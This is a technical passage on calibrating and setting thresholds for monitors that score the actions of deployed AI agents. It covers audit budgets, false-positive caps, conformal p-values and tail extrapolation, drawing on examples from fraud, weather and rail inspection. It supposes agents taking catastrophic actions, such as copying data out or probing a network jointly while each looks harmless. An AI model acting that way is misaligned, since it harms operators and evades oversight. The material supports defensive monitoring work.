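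A simulation shows how strong the effect can be. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and noise with twice its variance. An ideal forecaster predicts the predictable part exactly, and no forecast can do better. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

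Like class-balanced ECE, an evaluation that contains only harmful actions would rank the overconfident monitor above the calibrated one. It would rank a monitor that scored all million actions 0.9 even higher. TPR also uses only harmful actions, but measuring it at a fixed FPR avoids this problem. If a monitor raised all its scores by the same amount, the threshold that flags 0.01% of benign actions would rise by that amount too, and the TPR would not change.

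An evaluator can test calibration by grouping actions by their score. If a score of 0.0005 is accurate, one in 2,000 of the actions that receive it is harmful, and the evaluator can compare that rate with the observed one. This comparison is impossible if the actions were selected because they turned out to be harmful. If investigators learn after an incident that the monitor gave the harmful action a score of 0.0005, that alone does not show a calibration error. They would have to check how many other actions with similar scores were harmful.

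Lerch and colleagues also consider weighted scores, which include every case but give more weight to predictions about high levels. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster again ranked first under a weighted version of CRPS, scoring 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575. But weighting did not make wrong forecasts easier to detect. In several of their tests with few extreme cases, ordinary log loss was more likely to identify the correct distribution.

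### Training for tail calibration

Developers could try to build tail calibration into a model from the start. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tried this with three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. It checked both of Allen and colleagues' conditions at 12.5 m/s, a level that about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. Three types of model, from a simple linear one to a generative neural network, had poorly calibrated tails after ordinary training on CRPS.

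The researchers then trained each type again with an extra term in the training objective. One version added a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, and another added a CRPS weighted towards high winds. The table gives the change in each error on new data, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.77% |
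| Linear | Weighted score | −45% | +14% | +0.09% |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.12% |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution | Weighted score | −49% | −10% | +0.11% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +0.98% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted score | −49% | −1% | +0.15% |

The 187% deterioration in the linear model's overall calibration is less alarming than it looks, because the model was well calibrated overall to begin with and its tail improved by more in absolute terms. The weighted score still seems the better choice, since it improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% for all three models with very little loss elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues also tried a penalty for the severity condition alone, which improved the predicted excesses but severely worsened every other measure, much as the forecaster's dilemma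 would suggest.

When each neural network was trained 100 times, with only the random elements of training changed, the 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tails differed widely. Developers who retrain a monitor and check only its average metrics could miss a similar change in the tail. The size of the gains is harder to transfer to monitors, because a level that one wind observation in forty exceeds is far less extreme than a threshold that one action in 10,000 exceeds. The penalty also relies on many observed exceedances, which catastrophic actions do not provide.

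### When the ranking is enough

An operator who audits the top hundred actions every day might object that tail calibration is unnecessary, because only the order of the scores decides which actions are audited.

For one stream of actions and a fixed number of audits, the objection is correct, and the operator does not need to calibrate the monitor. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that compete for a fixed quota, such as the allocation of intensive-care beds, from decisions that can be made one at a time. For a known quota of K cases, it recommends measures such as the precision among the top K or the share of all positives found among them. Both depend on the order of the scores, not their values.

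The objection fails when the operator has to combine more than one ranking. Suppose the million daily actions come equally from coding agents and email agents, each with its own monitor. Among the coding agents' actions, the top fifty each have a 0.0009 probability of being catastrophic, and the next fifty 0.0003. For the email agents, the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.00005. If the email monitor gives higher raw scores, a merged list could send a hundred email actions a day to audit, and the staff would find a catastrophic action about every 133 days. FPR calibration would put both monitors on one scale and select about fifty actions from each stream, so the staff would find one every 20 days. Ranking by accurate probabilities would select all hundred from the coding agents, and the staff would find one about every 17 days.

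Most of the gain in this example comes from FPR calibration, which needs only benign data. The last step depends on knowing that harm is more likely in one stream, and establishing that through audits would take a long time. Twenty days of fifty audits per stream would yield on average 0.9 catastrophic actions from the coding agents and 0.1 from the email agents.

New releases of a monitor cause a similar problem. If a new version scores everything slightly higher, a threshold of 8.8 that used to flag 100 actions a day might flag 400. Sorting actions by score at the end of the day would hide the change, but a threshold set in advance would overload the staff. Berlin designed FPR calibration for this case. Developers fit a new mapping for each release, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps its target FPR of 0.01% even though the corresponding raw score has changed. Automatic blocks and alerts that depend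 on the score can then stay as they are.

When several monitors score the same action, adding their raw scores can give one monitor too much weight. For example, a language model's score between 1 and 10 would dominate a probe's score between 0 and 1. Berlin cites earlier work that converts each detector's score to a p-value, which measures how rare such a score is among normal cases, and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. Suppose two monitors each give an action a rarity of one in 1,000. If their scores are independent among benign actions, the combined rarity is about one in 67,000. An action with rarities of one in 10,000 and one in two gets about one in 1,800, so moderate suspicion from both monitors outranks strong suspicion from one. But if the monitors always agreed, the first action's true rarity would still be one in 1,000. The earlier work includes a correction for such correlation.

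A ranking also cannot show whether a hundred audits a day is the right number. With calibrated probabilities, Flores and colleagues' rule is to act on a case when its probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If an audit costs $20 and catching a catastrophic action saves $1 million, the break-even probability is 0.00002. If the next hundred actions in the ranking each have a probability of 0.0001, auditing them would cost $2,000 and save $10,000 on average. At the calibrated monitor's usual score for unflagged actions, 0.00000005, a $20 audit would save five cents on average. When the costs are uncertain, Flores and colleagues suggest comparing models by versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range of cost ratios.

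The decision to halt a deployment depends even more on the scale of the scores. If each catastrophic action causes a loss of $1 million, the one that passes unaudited every twenty days costs an average of $50,000 a day. A company that would lose $200,000 a day by stopping its agents would therefore keep them running. If it trusted the overconfident monitor's scores, it would expect 90 catastrophic actions a day among the flagged ones alone and would stop at once. For such decisions, FPR calibration can supply only the number of audits. For instance, it can show that lowering the calibrated threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise that number from about 100 to about 1,000 a day, but not how many more catastrophic actions those audits would find, because that depends on the probability of harm.

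## Setting a threshold from benign scores

In the million-action deployment, a threshold set in advance should send about 100 benign actions a day to audit, which is an FPR of 0.01%. The operator can set this threshold from benign scores alone. About 30,000 scores are enough for a statistical guarantee that the FPR stays within the limit, but the threshold may then be much stricter than necessary. Estimating the FPR to within half its value requires about 160,000 scores.

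### The Neyman–Pearson criterion

The operator's aim is known in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which is to find the rule with the highest TPR among all rules with an FPR of at most α. Here α is the cap of 0.01%. Applying the criterion doesn't require knowing the base rate or deciding how to weigh misses against false alarms. By contrast, a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible would do best by flagging nothing, because that is wrong only once in ten million actions.

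If an operator knew how both benign and harmful actions were distributed, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* restates, would give the best rule. The rule divides an action's probability among harmful actions by its probability among benign ones. It flags the action if this likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, which the operator chooses so that the FPR equals α. Suppose copying data to an outside address makes up 2% of harmful actions and 0.001% of benign ones, while listing a directory makes up 5% of both. Their ratios are 2,000 and 1, so the rule would flag the copying first.

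Nobody knows the distribution of harmful actions, so in practice the operator takes the monitor's ranking as given and chooses only the threshold. Lowering the threshold can add flags but never removes any, so the TPR cannot fall. The best threshold is therefore the lowest one that keeps the FPR within the cap, and finding it requires only benign scores.

### From sorted scores to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

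1. Hold out a calibration set of n benign actions that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Score them with the finished monitor and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a rank k, and use the k-th highest score as the threshold.
4. Flag a new action only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

The first step matters because a monitor often gives lower scores to benign actions it has trained on than to new ones, so a threshold set from training actions would be too low. In the million-action deployment, the operator could use a day of ordinary traffic as the calibration set without labelling it, since only one day in ten would contain a catastrophic action. If that action had the highest score, it would move every other score down one rank. This would hardly matter when k is 100, but when k is 1, the harmful action's own score would become the threshold.

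The third step is the difficult one. The obvious choice is the empirical quantile, the lowest threshold with at most a fraction α of the calibration scores above it. With a million benign scores and a cap of 0.01%, this is the 101st highest score, which has 100 scores above it.

### Why the plain quantile exceeds the cap

Let t be the true threshold, the score that exactly 0.01% of all benign actions exceed. A million benign scores will contain 100 above t on average, but any particular million might contain 93 or 108. If there are 93, the 101st highest score lies below t, so using it as the threshold puts the FPR on new traffic above the cap. The plain quantile breaks the cap whenever 100 or fewer calibration scores are above t, which happens about 53% of the time, and otherwise stays within it.

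A simulation in Tong, Feng and Li (2016), *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, shows the same failure with a 5% cap on the FPR. The benign scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the harmful ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, so the researchers could calculate the true FPR of any threshold. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold from each dataset. Only about half of the thresholds met the cap. Cross-validation, which averaged the FPR over five parts of the benign data, did no better.

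More calibration data reduces the size of the excess but barely changes how often it occurs. With a million calibration scores, the plain quantile produces more than 120 benign flags a day only about 3% of the time, and many audit teams could handle that. With 10,000 scores, the threshold would be the second highest score, and one time in five it would flag more than 300 benign actions a day.

### The order-statistic rule

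An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample. Tong and colleagues choose the rank so that the FPR exceeds the cap with a probability of at most δ, for example 5%. Let X be the number of calibration scores above the true threshold t. If the n benign actions are independent, each has a probability α of scoring above t, so X follows a binomial distribution. The k-th highest score lies below t exactly when X is at most k − 1. The probability of breaking the cap, which they call the violation rate, is therefore

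v(k) = P(X ≤ k − 1) = Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The operator picks the largest k for which v(k) is at most δ. The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it works for any monitor. For a million benign scores, a cap of 0.01% and a δ of 5%, k is 84. The threshold moves from the 101st highest score to the 84th, and the monitor flags about 84 benign actions a day on average.

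With too few scores, no rank qualifies. The strictest choice is the highest score, with k = 1. It breaks the cap only if all n calibration scores lie below t, which has a probability of (1 − α)^n. Setting this to at most δ gives the smallest calibration set that permits any guarantee:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The minimum number of benign cases grows about tenfold each time the cap is divided by ten. At 95% confidence, it is 59 for a 5% cap, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

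Even a loose cap can require more benign cases than are available. Gao applied the same rule to a monitor for web agents with a 10% cap, which needs 29 independent benign cases for calibration, but had only 23. The monitor's policy therefore set no threshold. Without one, the monitor cannot raise false alarms, and Gao rightly does not count its FPR of zero as a success. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, use a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the group whose misdiagnosis they wanted to cap at 5%, which needs at least 59. To avoid this minimum, they assume that the data follow a normal distribution, so the guarantee depends on that assumption. Other ways to extrapolate beyond the data also require assumptions about the shape of the tail.

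A threshold set from barely enough benign scores tends to waste audits. With 29,956 scores, the threshold is the highest of them and benign flags average 33 a day. This number depends heavily on the calibration set, with a 5% chance of being below 2 and a 5% chance of being above 100. With 160,000 scores, the threshold is the 10th highest and the average rises to 62. With four million, it is the 367th highest and benign flags average 92, so the guarantee leaves an average of only eight of the hundred audits unused.

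Some intrusion detectors set the threshold at the highest benign score, whatever the sample size. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines detectors of this type that model how processes, files and network connections interact. If the threshold is the highest of N benign scores, a new benign case exceeds it with an average probability of 1/(N + 1), so the amount of data determines the FPR. For one detector, using only a sample of its day of benign calibration data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, with the same model and the same test scores. In the million-action deployment, a threshold set at the highest benign score from a full day's traffic would flag only about one benign action a day, leaving 99 audits unused.

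### How many scores a precise estimate needs

The order-statistic rule limits the FPR from above. An operator who also wants to know the FPR, perhaps to decide how many auditors to hire, needs more data. If the true FPR is p, a fixed threshold flags np of n benign actions on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). About 95% of the time, the count falls within two standard deviations of its average, so the relative error is at most 2/√(np). Setting this equal to the tolerable error r and solving for n gives Berlin's planning rule:

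n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

For an FPR of 0.01% and an error of ±50%, n is 4 / (0.25 × 0.0001), or 160,000.

| FPR | Smallest set for a 95% guarantee | Estimate within ±50% | Estimate within ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 320 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 160,000 | 4,000,000 |

The size of the error depends on how many benign scores fall above the threshold. An error of ±50% always takes about 16 such scores, and ±10% takes about 400. The million-action deployment produces the 160,000 actions needed for ±50% in less than four hours and the four million needed for ±10% in four days, so collecting enough scores is not its main difficulty. A new deployment, or one where each calibration case must be checked by hand to confirm it is benign, may struggle to collect even 30,000.

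The planning rule uses a normal approximation, which fails for small counts. If a threshold flags none of 10,000 new benign actions, the approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the FPR were certainly zero. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this. For x flags among n benign actions, the upper end of the 95% interval is the FPR at which x or fewer flags would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the FPR at which x or more would.

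When there are no flags, only an upper limit is useful, so the whole 5% error probability can go to that limit. The limit p then satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no flags in 10,000 benign actions, the operator can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 benign flags a day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign actions without a flag, close to the 29,956 in the table, which comes from the same equation.

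### Berlin's test on card fraud

Berlin's FPR calibration estimates the whole curve from raw score to FPR instead of a single threshold. It sorts the n benign scores and assigns an FPR to each. A new benign case exceeds the k-th highest score with an average probability of k/(n + 1), so k/n would be slightly too high. Berlin uses a similar correction based on medians, (k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365). The correction makes little practical difference. With 50,000 benign scores and an FPR of 0.1%, it changes the assigned FPR by about 0.6%, while the sampling error is about ±28%.

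The method then draws straight lines between the labelled points to find a raw threshold for any FPR, and converts the FPR to a calibrated score on the logarithmic scale. An FPR of 10% gets a score of 0.1, 1% gets 0.3, 0.1% gets 0.5 and 0.01% gets 0.7. Between these points, the score changes linearly with the logarithm of the FPR, so an FPR of 0.032%, halfway between 0.1% and 0.01% on that scale, gets 0.6. Berlin stores about 10,000 points of the finished curve. The file was 54 to 161 KB for calibration sets of 1,000 to 10 million benign scores.

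The test used 284,807 European card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent, divided into three parts:

- 85,442 transactions, 148 of them fraudulent, to train the detector, a logistic regression
- 59,809 transactions, 103 of them fraudulent, to fit the calibration, which used only the 59,706 benign ones
- 139,556 transactions, 241 of them fraudulent, to test the result, leaving 139,315 benign ones for measuring the FPR

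Berlin chose logistic regression over boosted trees, a more powerful type of model, because the trees' highest scores bunched together at an FPR of around 0.1%, which made them too coarse for testing lower FPRs.

| Target FPR | Calibrated score | Raw score | FPR on the calibration set | FPR on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 9.999% | 10.053% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.0036 | 0.9999% | 1.023% |
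| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1005% | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.0100% | 0.0093% |

The realised FPR, measured on held-out data, was within 2.3% of the target in the first three rows. At the 0.01% target, the threshold flagged 13 of the 139,315 benign transactions. Flagging 14 would have matched the target, and Berlin gives the error as 7.2%. The exact 95% interval for this FPR is 0.0050% to 0.0160%, which would mean 50 to 160 benign flags a day in the million-action deployment.

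An error of 7% is smaller than expected from the method with this much data. About six of the 59,706 benign calibration scores lay above the 0.01% threshold, and the planning rule gives a margin of ±82% for six scores. Another random split of the same transactions could easily have produced a much larger error. The results at 10%, 1% and 0.1% are better evidence for the method, because at least 60 calibration scores lay above each of those thresholds.

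Berlin's method estimates the FPR but does not guarantee a cap. With the same 59,706 scores, the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence would have set the threshold at the second-highest score, and the detector would have flagged about a third as many benign transactions on average. The estimate is the better choice for an operator who can occasionally work through 160 alarms instead of 100, since the stricter threshold would miss more fraud. The guarantee is worth more if any alarm beyond the hundredth would go unread.

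### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference is a family of methods that turn the scores of any model into statistical statements by comparing them with held-out scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to cases that differ from a benign reference set. In terms of suspicion scores, the conformal p-value of a new action with score s is

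p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

If 49 of 999,999 benign calibration scores are at least as high as the new action's, its p-value is 50 in a million, or 0.00005. The rule "flag if p is at most α" is equivalent to flagging scores above the kth-highest benign score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.01% cap needs only 9,999 benign scores, a third as many as the order-statistic rule requires.

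The p-value method needs fewer benign scores because its guarantee is weaker. A benign action gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, but only on average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. The FPR varies between sets, following a beta distribution with mean k/(n + 1), and for a particular set it can be well above α. With 9,999 scores and the threshold set at the highest one, the FPR exceeds 0.01% for about 37% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues describe the average guarantee as one for many practitioners, each with their own data. That may not satisfy a company that will use a single calibration set for millions of actions.

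*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a detector for groups of agents that jointly probe a network while each looks harmless, has a guarantee of this type. It targets a 1% FPR and was calibrated on 299 benign traffic streams, each scored by its highest value. The conformal rule set the threshold at the third highest of the 299 scores. The average FPR is then exactly 1%, but the chance that it exceeds 1% for this particular calibration set is about 42%. Having 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1% would require setting the threshold at the highest score, because 299 streams is the minimum for that level of confidence.

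The order-statistic rule gives that confidence for one cap, which the operator must choose before looking at the scores. An operator who wants to look at the whole curve first and then pick a threshold needs a bound that holds at every threshold at once. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a general inequality that adds the same margin everywhere:

FPR ≤ q + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

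where q is the target share of calibration scores above the threshold. For a million scores and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.136 percentage points. A target of 0.01% therefore comes with a guarantee of only 0.146%, or 1,460 benign flags a day, and reducing the margin itself to 0.01 points would take 184 million scores. Bates and colleagues instead build bounds that are tightest at the extreme scores. One of them would allow a threshold at the 68th highest of a million scores for a cap of 0.01%.

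The methods differ only in the rank they select from the same sorted list. For a million benign calibration scores and a cap of 100 benign flags per million actions, the results are:

| Method | Threshold | Average benign flags a day | Chance that the FPR exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 101st highest | 101 | 53% |
| Conformal p-value | 100th highest | 100 | 49% |
| Order-statistic rule, 95% confidence | 84th highest | 84 | 5% |
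| Bound for every threshold, 95% confidence | 68th highest | 68 | 0.03% |
| Highest benign score | Highest | 1 | Practically zero |

Using p-values for more than a single threshold requires care because every new action is compared with the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, the new p-values will all tend to be too small. Suppose an operator uses Fisher's method to combine the p-values of many actions and test whether a batch of traffic contains anything unusual. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new actions as calibration scores, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate would be at least 71.7%.

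Conformal p-values can also be used to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by comparing the sorted p-values with a rising series of limits, and Bates and colleagues prove that it remains valid for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. But to flag a single action out of a million at a false discovery rate of 50%, the procedure requires a p-value of at most 0.5 in a million. This would take about two million benign calibration scores, and the catastrophic action would have to score above all of them.

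### What the cap leaves open

All these guarantees assume that the calibration scores are independent and come from the same distribution as new benign traffic. Repeated actions within a task and changes in the agents' work can break that assumption. Even when it holds, a guarantee on the FPR places no lower limit on the TPR. Tong and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the data, no one can prove that a rule of this type comes close to the best possible TPR.

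Gao distinguishes having enough benign data to certify a threshold from having a certified threshold that catches much harm. More benign data helps only with certification. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), for example, set thresholds for seven monitors using 10,000 benign prompts, more than three times the minimum for a 0.1% cap. At that cap, two monitors caught none of the harmful requests the model had answered. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that a single calibrated threshold is a simple and effective way to obtain guarantees, but notes that the monitor is only as good as its signal.

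An operator could instead require a minimum TPR and then make the FPR as low as possible, as doctors do in a medical example from *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*. The order-statistic rule also works for this, using harmful scores instead of benign ones. To guarantee a TPR of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the operator would need 29 independent harmful actions and would set the threshold just below their lowest score. At one catastrophic action every ten days, collecting 29 would take 290 days, even if the staff recognised every one. The FPR at that threshold could also be far above 0.01%.

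## Estimating thresholds beyond the range of the data

An operator needs about 30,000 benign scores to guarantee an FPR of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence. With only 20,000, an average of two scores lie above the correct threshold, so the values of the highest few depend largely on chance. The operator can abstain, as Gao's monitor for web agents did, or accept a higher FPR limit. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 20,000 scores guarantees an FPR of at most 0.015% with the same confidence.

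The alternative is to assume that the tail has a mathematical shape, fit that shape to a few hundred fairly high scores, and calculate the threshold from the fitted curve. The shape comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate hundred-year floods. The million-action deployment hardly needs extrapolation, because it collects enough scores within hours. The method is more useful for small deployments, hand-checked calibration sets and targets far below 0.01%.

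### The generalised Pareto tail

The method starts from a high level u, such as the score that 1% of benign actions exceed. For each score above u, it takes the excess, which is the score minus u. As Belzile and Davison (2026) explain in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, the distribution of the excesses approaches a single family, the generalised Pareto distribution, as u rises towards the highest possible score. This holds under mild conditions, whatever the ordinary scores look like:

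share of excesses larger than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures the spread of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail, in which the number of scores above a threshold falls to about 37% of its previous value each time the threshold rises by σ. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a highest possible score, u − σ/ξ.

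If a share ζ of all benign scores lies above u, the share above a threshold t is ζ × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to the target FPR, q, and solving for t gives

t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(q/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1]

or t = u + σ × ln(ζ/q) when ξ is 0.

With 20,000 benign scores and u at the top 1%, there are 200 excesses and ζ is 0.01. For a target of 0.01%, q/ζ is also 0.01, so one excess in a hundred should lie above the threshold. The threshold is 4.6σ above u if the tail is exponential, 5.8σ if the shape is 0.1, and 9.9σ if the shape is 0.3. The table shows how many benign actions each threshold would flag per day in the million-action deployment, under different true shapes with the same σ.

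| Assumed shape | Threshold above u | Flags if the true shape is 0 | Flags if it is 0.1 | Flags if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6σ | 100 | 226 | 554 |
| 0.1 | 5.8σ | 29 | 100 | 341 |
| 0.3 | 9.9σ | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The disagreement grows as the extrapolation goes further beyond the data. For a target of one false alarm per million benign actions, the same three shape values give thresholds 9.2σ, 15.1σ and 49.5σ above u.

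### How well 200 excesses determine the shape

The usual way to estimate σ and ξ is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. In large samples the estimate of ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. With 200 excesses and a true shape of 0, the standard error is 0.071. The estimate would then be above 0.1 about 8% of the time, and if the true shape were 0.1, it would be below 0 about 10% of the time. Confusing 0 with 0.3 is much less likely, because they are more than four standard errors apart.

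Distinguishing 0 from 0.1 equally well would take nearly 2,000 excesses. If 1% of benign scores exceed u, that requires nearly 200,000 benign scores, but 160,000 are enough to estimate an FPR of 0.01% directly to within half its value.

The threshold is somewhat more stable than the shape, because a fit that overestimates ξ tends to underestimate σ. If the true shape is 0.1, the large-sample formulas imply that 95% of fitted thresholds would flag between about 40 and 300 benign actions a day. Using the second-highest of the 20,000 scores as the threshold, without a fit, would give a range of 12 to 280. The fit mainly helps by avoiding thresholds that leave most of the audit budget unused. It makes the threshold about as precise as an unfitted one based on roughly 35,000 scores.

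Fixing the shape in advance saves much more data. If the operator assumes an exponential tail and is right, the range narrows to between about 50 and 190 flags, and the 20,000 scores give the precision that would otherwise take roughly 90,000. If the assumption is wrong, more data would not correct the error. When the true shape is 0.1, the fit partly compensates with a larger σ, but the threshold still flags about 160 benign actions a day, and when the true shape is 0.3 it flags about 260.

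Gibert, Patel and Chellappa (2015), in *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection*, accepted this risk because they had very few excesses. They worked with 813,148 images of rail fasteners from 85 miles of track, 1,087 of which showed defects. Lighting and debris changed along the route, so a fixed threshold produced bursts of false alarms. They wanted to set a separate threshold for each image using the 101 images around it, but the top 5% of those provides only five excesses. Thresholds fitted to five excesses varied so much that they performed worse than a fixed threshold.

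They therefore set ξ to 0 and stabilised the estimate of σ with earlier data, weighted as several hundred additional excesses. At an FPR of 0.1%, the share of defects caught rose from 95.40% to 99.26%. The gain shows that an approximate tail can be useful when it lets the threshold follow changing conditions, though it does not show that the true ξ was 0.

### Where the tail begins

The operator must also choose u, which extreme value statisticians also call a threshold, though it is separate from the audit threshold t. If u is too low, the excesses include ordinary scores that do not follow the generalised Pareto distribution, which biases the fit. If u is too high, too few excesses remain. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Bader, Yan and Zhang, 2016) mentions two rules of thumb: use the top 10% of the data, or use the highest √n values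 from a sample of size n. For 20,000 scores, these give 2,000 and about 141 excesses.

Normally distributed scores illustrate the bias. Their shape approaches its limit of 0 so slowly that, as Belzile and Davison note, it is negative for all practical purposes. Their formula gives a local shape of about −0.27 at the top 10% of scores, −0.13 at the top 1% and −0.06 at the top 0.01%. A fit above a low u therefore estimates a shape that no longer holds at the threshold. Fixing ξ at the theoretically correct limit of 0 doesn't solve the problem either. If the operator did so and fitted the top 1%, the threshold would flag only about 50 benign actions a day instead of 100.

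Bader and colleagues choose the level automatically by testing a series of candidates and taking the lowest one above which the distribution fits adequately. A weak test can by chance pass a level that is too low, so they add stopping rules meant to limit errors across the series. The proofs for these rules assume that the tests are independent, but these tests share most of their data.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing u and find none that is best for all distributions. In their simulations, which estimated the 0.999 quantile, many automated procedures returned the lowest level available. They also applied most of the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, collected over 139 years, to estimate the 100-year level. That level lies near the edge of the data, as the 0.01% threshold does with 20,000 scores.

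Procedures that fitted the generalised Pareto distribution used from 34 to 663 excesses and gave shapes between 0.07 and 0.24. Their estimates of the 100-year level still agreed fairly well, at 108 to 125 mm. A second group of procedures, most of which assume a positive shape, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. An operator should therefore refit at several values of u and compare the resulting thresholds as well as the shapes. If the thresholds differ widely, the extrapolation is unreliable.

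### Bounded and saturated scores

Many monitors report scores between 0 and 1, but a tail fit can produce a threshold outside that range. If u is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, a shape of 0.1 gives a threshold of 1.18, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. Scores with an upper limit cannot have a positive limiting shape. With the same u and σ, a shape of −0.25 gives a fitted tail that ends at 1 and a threshold of 0.873.

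A common remedy is to convert each score S to its logit, ln(S/(1 − S)), which can take any value. A score of 0.999 becomes 6.9 and a score of 0.9999 becomes 9.2, so the transform spreads out scores crowded near 1. A threshold fitted on the logit scale always converts back to a score below 1.

The logit preserves the order of the scores, so it affects an extrapolated threshold but not one chosen by rank. If the raw scores follow the tail with a shape of −0.25, their logits approach an exponential tail at the extreme end, and an operator might reasonably fit one. Even with unlimited data, that fit would put the threshold at 0.892 instead of 0.873, and the monitor would flag about 53 benign actions a day instead of 100. The operator should check the fit on the scale used to set the threshold.

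Neither scale helps if the scores have saturated. If ten of the 20,000 benign actions score exactly 1, a threshold just below 1 would flag about 500 actions a day, and a threshold of 1 would flag nothing. No fitted curve can recover the order of those ten actions. If rounding caused the saturation, the developer may be able to avoid it by saving the logits before the monitor converts them to probabilities. Rounding the logits to one decimal place is less serious, because a fit can treat a score of 9.2 as any value between 9.15 and 9.25.

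### Target and achieved false-alarm rates

In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) compared target and achieved FPRs for an anomaly detector on seven public datasets. The detector models normal records as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and gives high scores to records that are improbable under that model. Asadi fitted generalised Pareto tails to the scores of normal training records and measured the FPR on held-out normal records, averaging over five random splits.

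| Dataset | Features per record | FPR at a 1% target | FPR at a 0.1% target | Anomalies caught at the 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

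At the 1% target, five of the seven rates were close. At 0.1% the errors were larger, with rates ranging from a tenth of the target on KDD-http to twelve times it on Optdigits. Asadi attributes the worst results to the difficulty of modelling records with many features. Calibrating on training records instead of held-out ones may also have contributed.

Even the 0.1% target required little extrapolation. The smallest training sets had about 3,000 normal records, so about three scores should lie above the correct threshold. Asadi did not test rates so low that the data would contain no scores above the threshold. The method would save the most data at those rates.

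Extrapolation can greatly underestimate a threshold, as it does for Berlin's fraud detector. On the logit scale, a generalised Pareto tail through the detector's raw thresholds for FPRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1% has a shape parameter of about 0.07 and gives a threshold of about 0.14 for an FPR of 0.01%. The actual threshold was 0.9993. Presumably the detector could barely distinguish a few legitimate transactions from fraud, and this could not be predicted from the lower scores.

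The same could happen with AI agents. Most of the top 1% of benign scores might come from routine network commands, while the very highest come from authorised security tests. If only three of the 200 excesses come from security tests, the fit will mostly describe network commands.

### Extrapolating the true-positive rate

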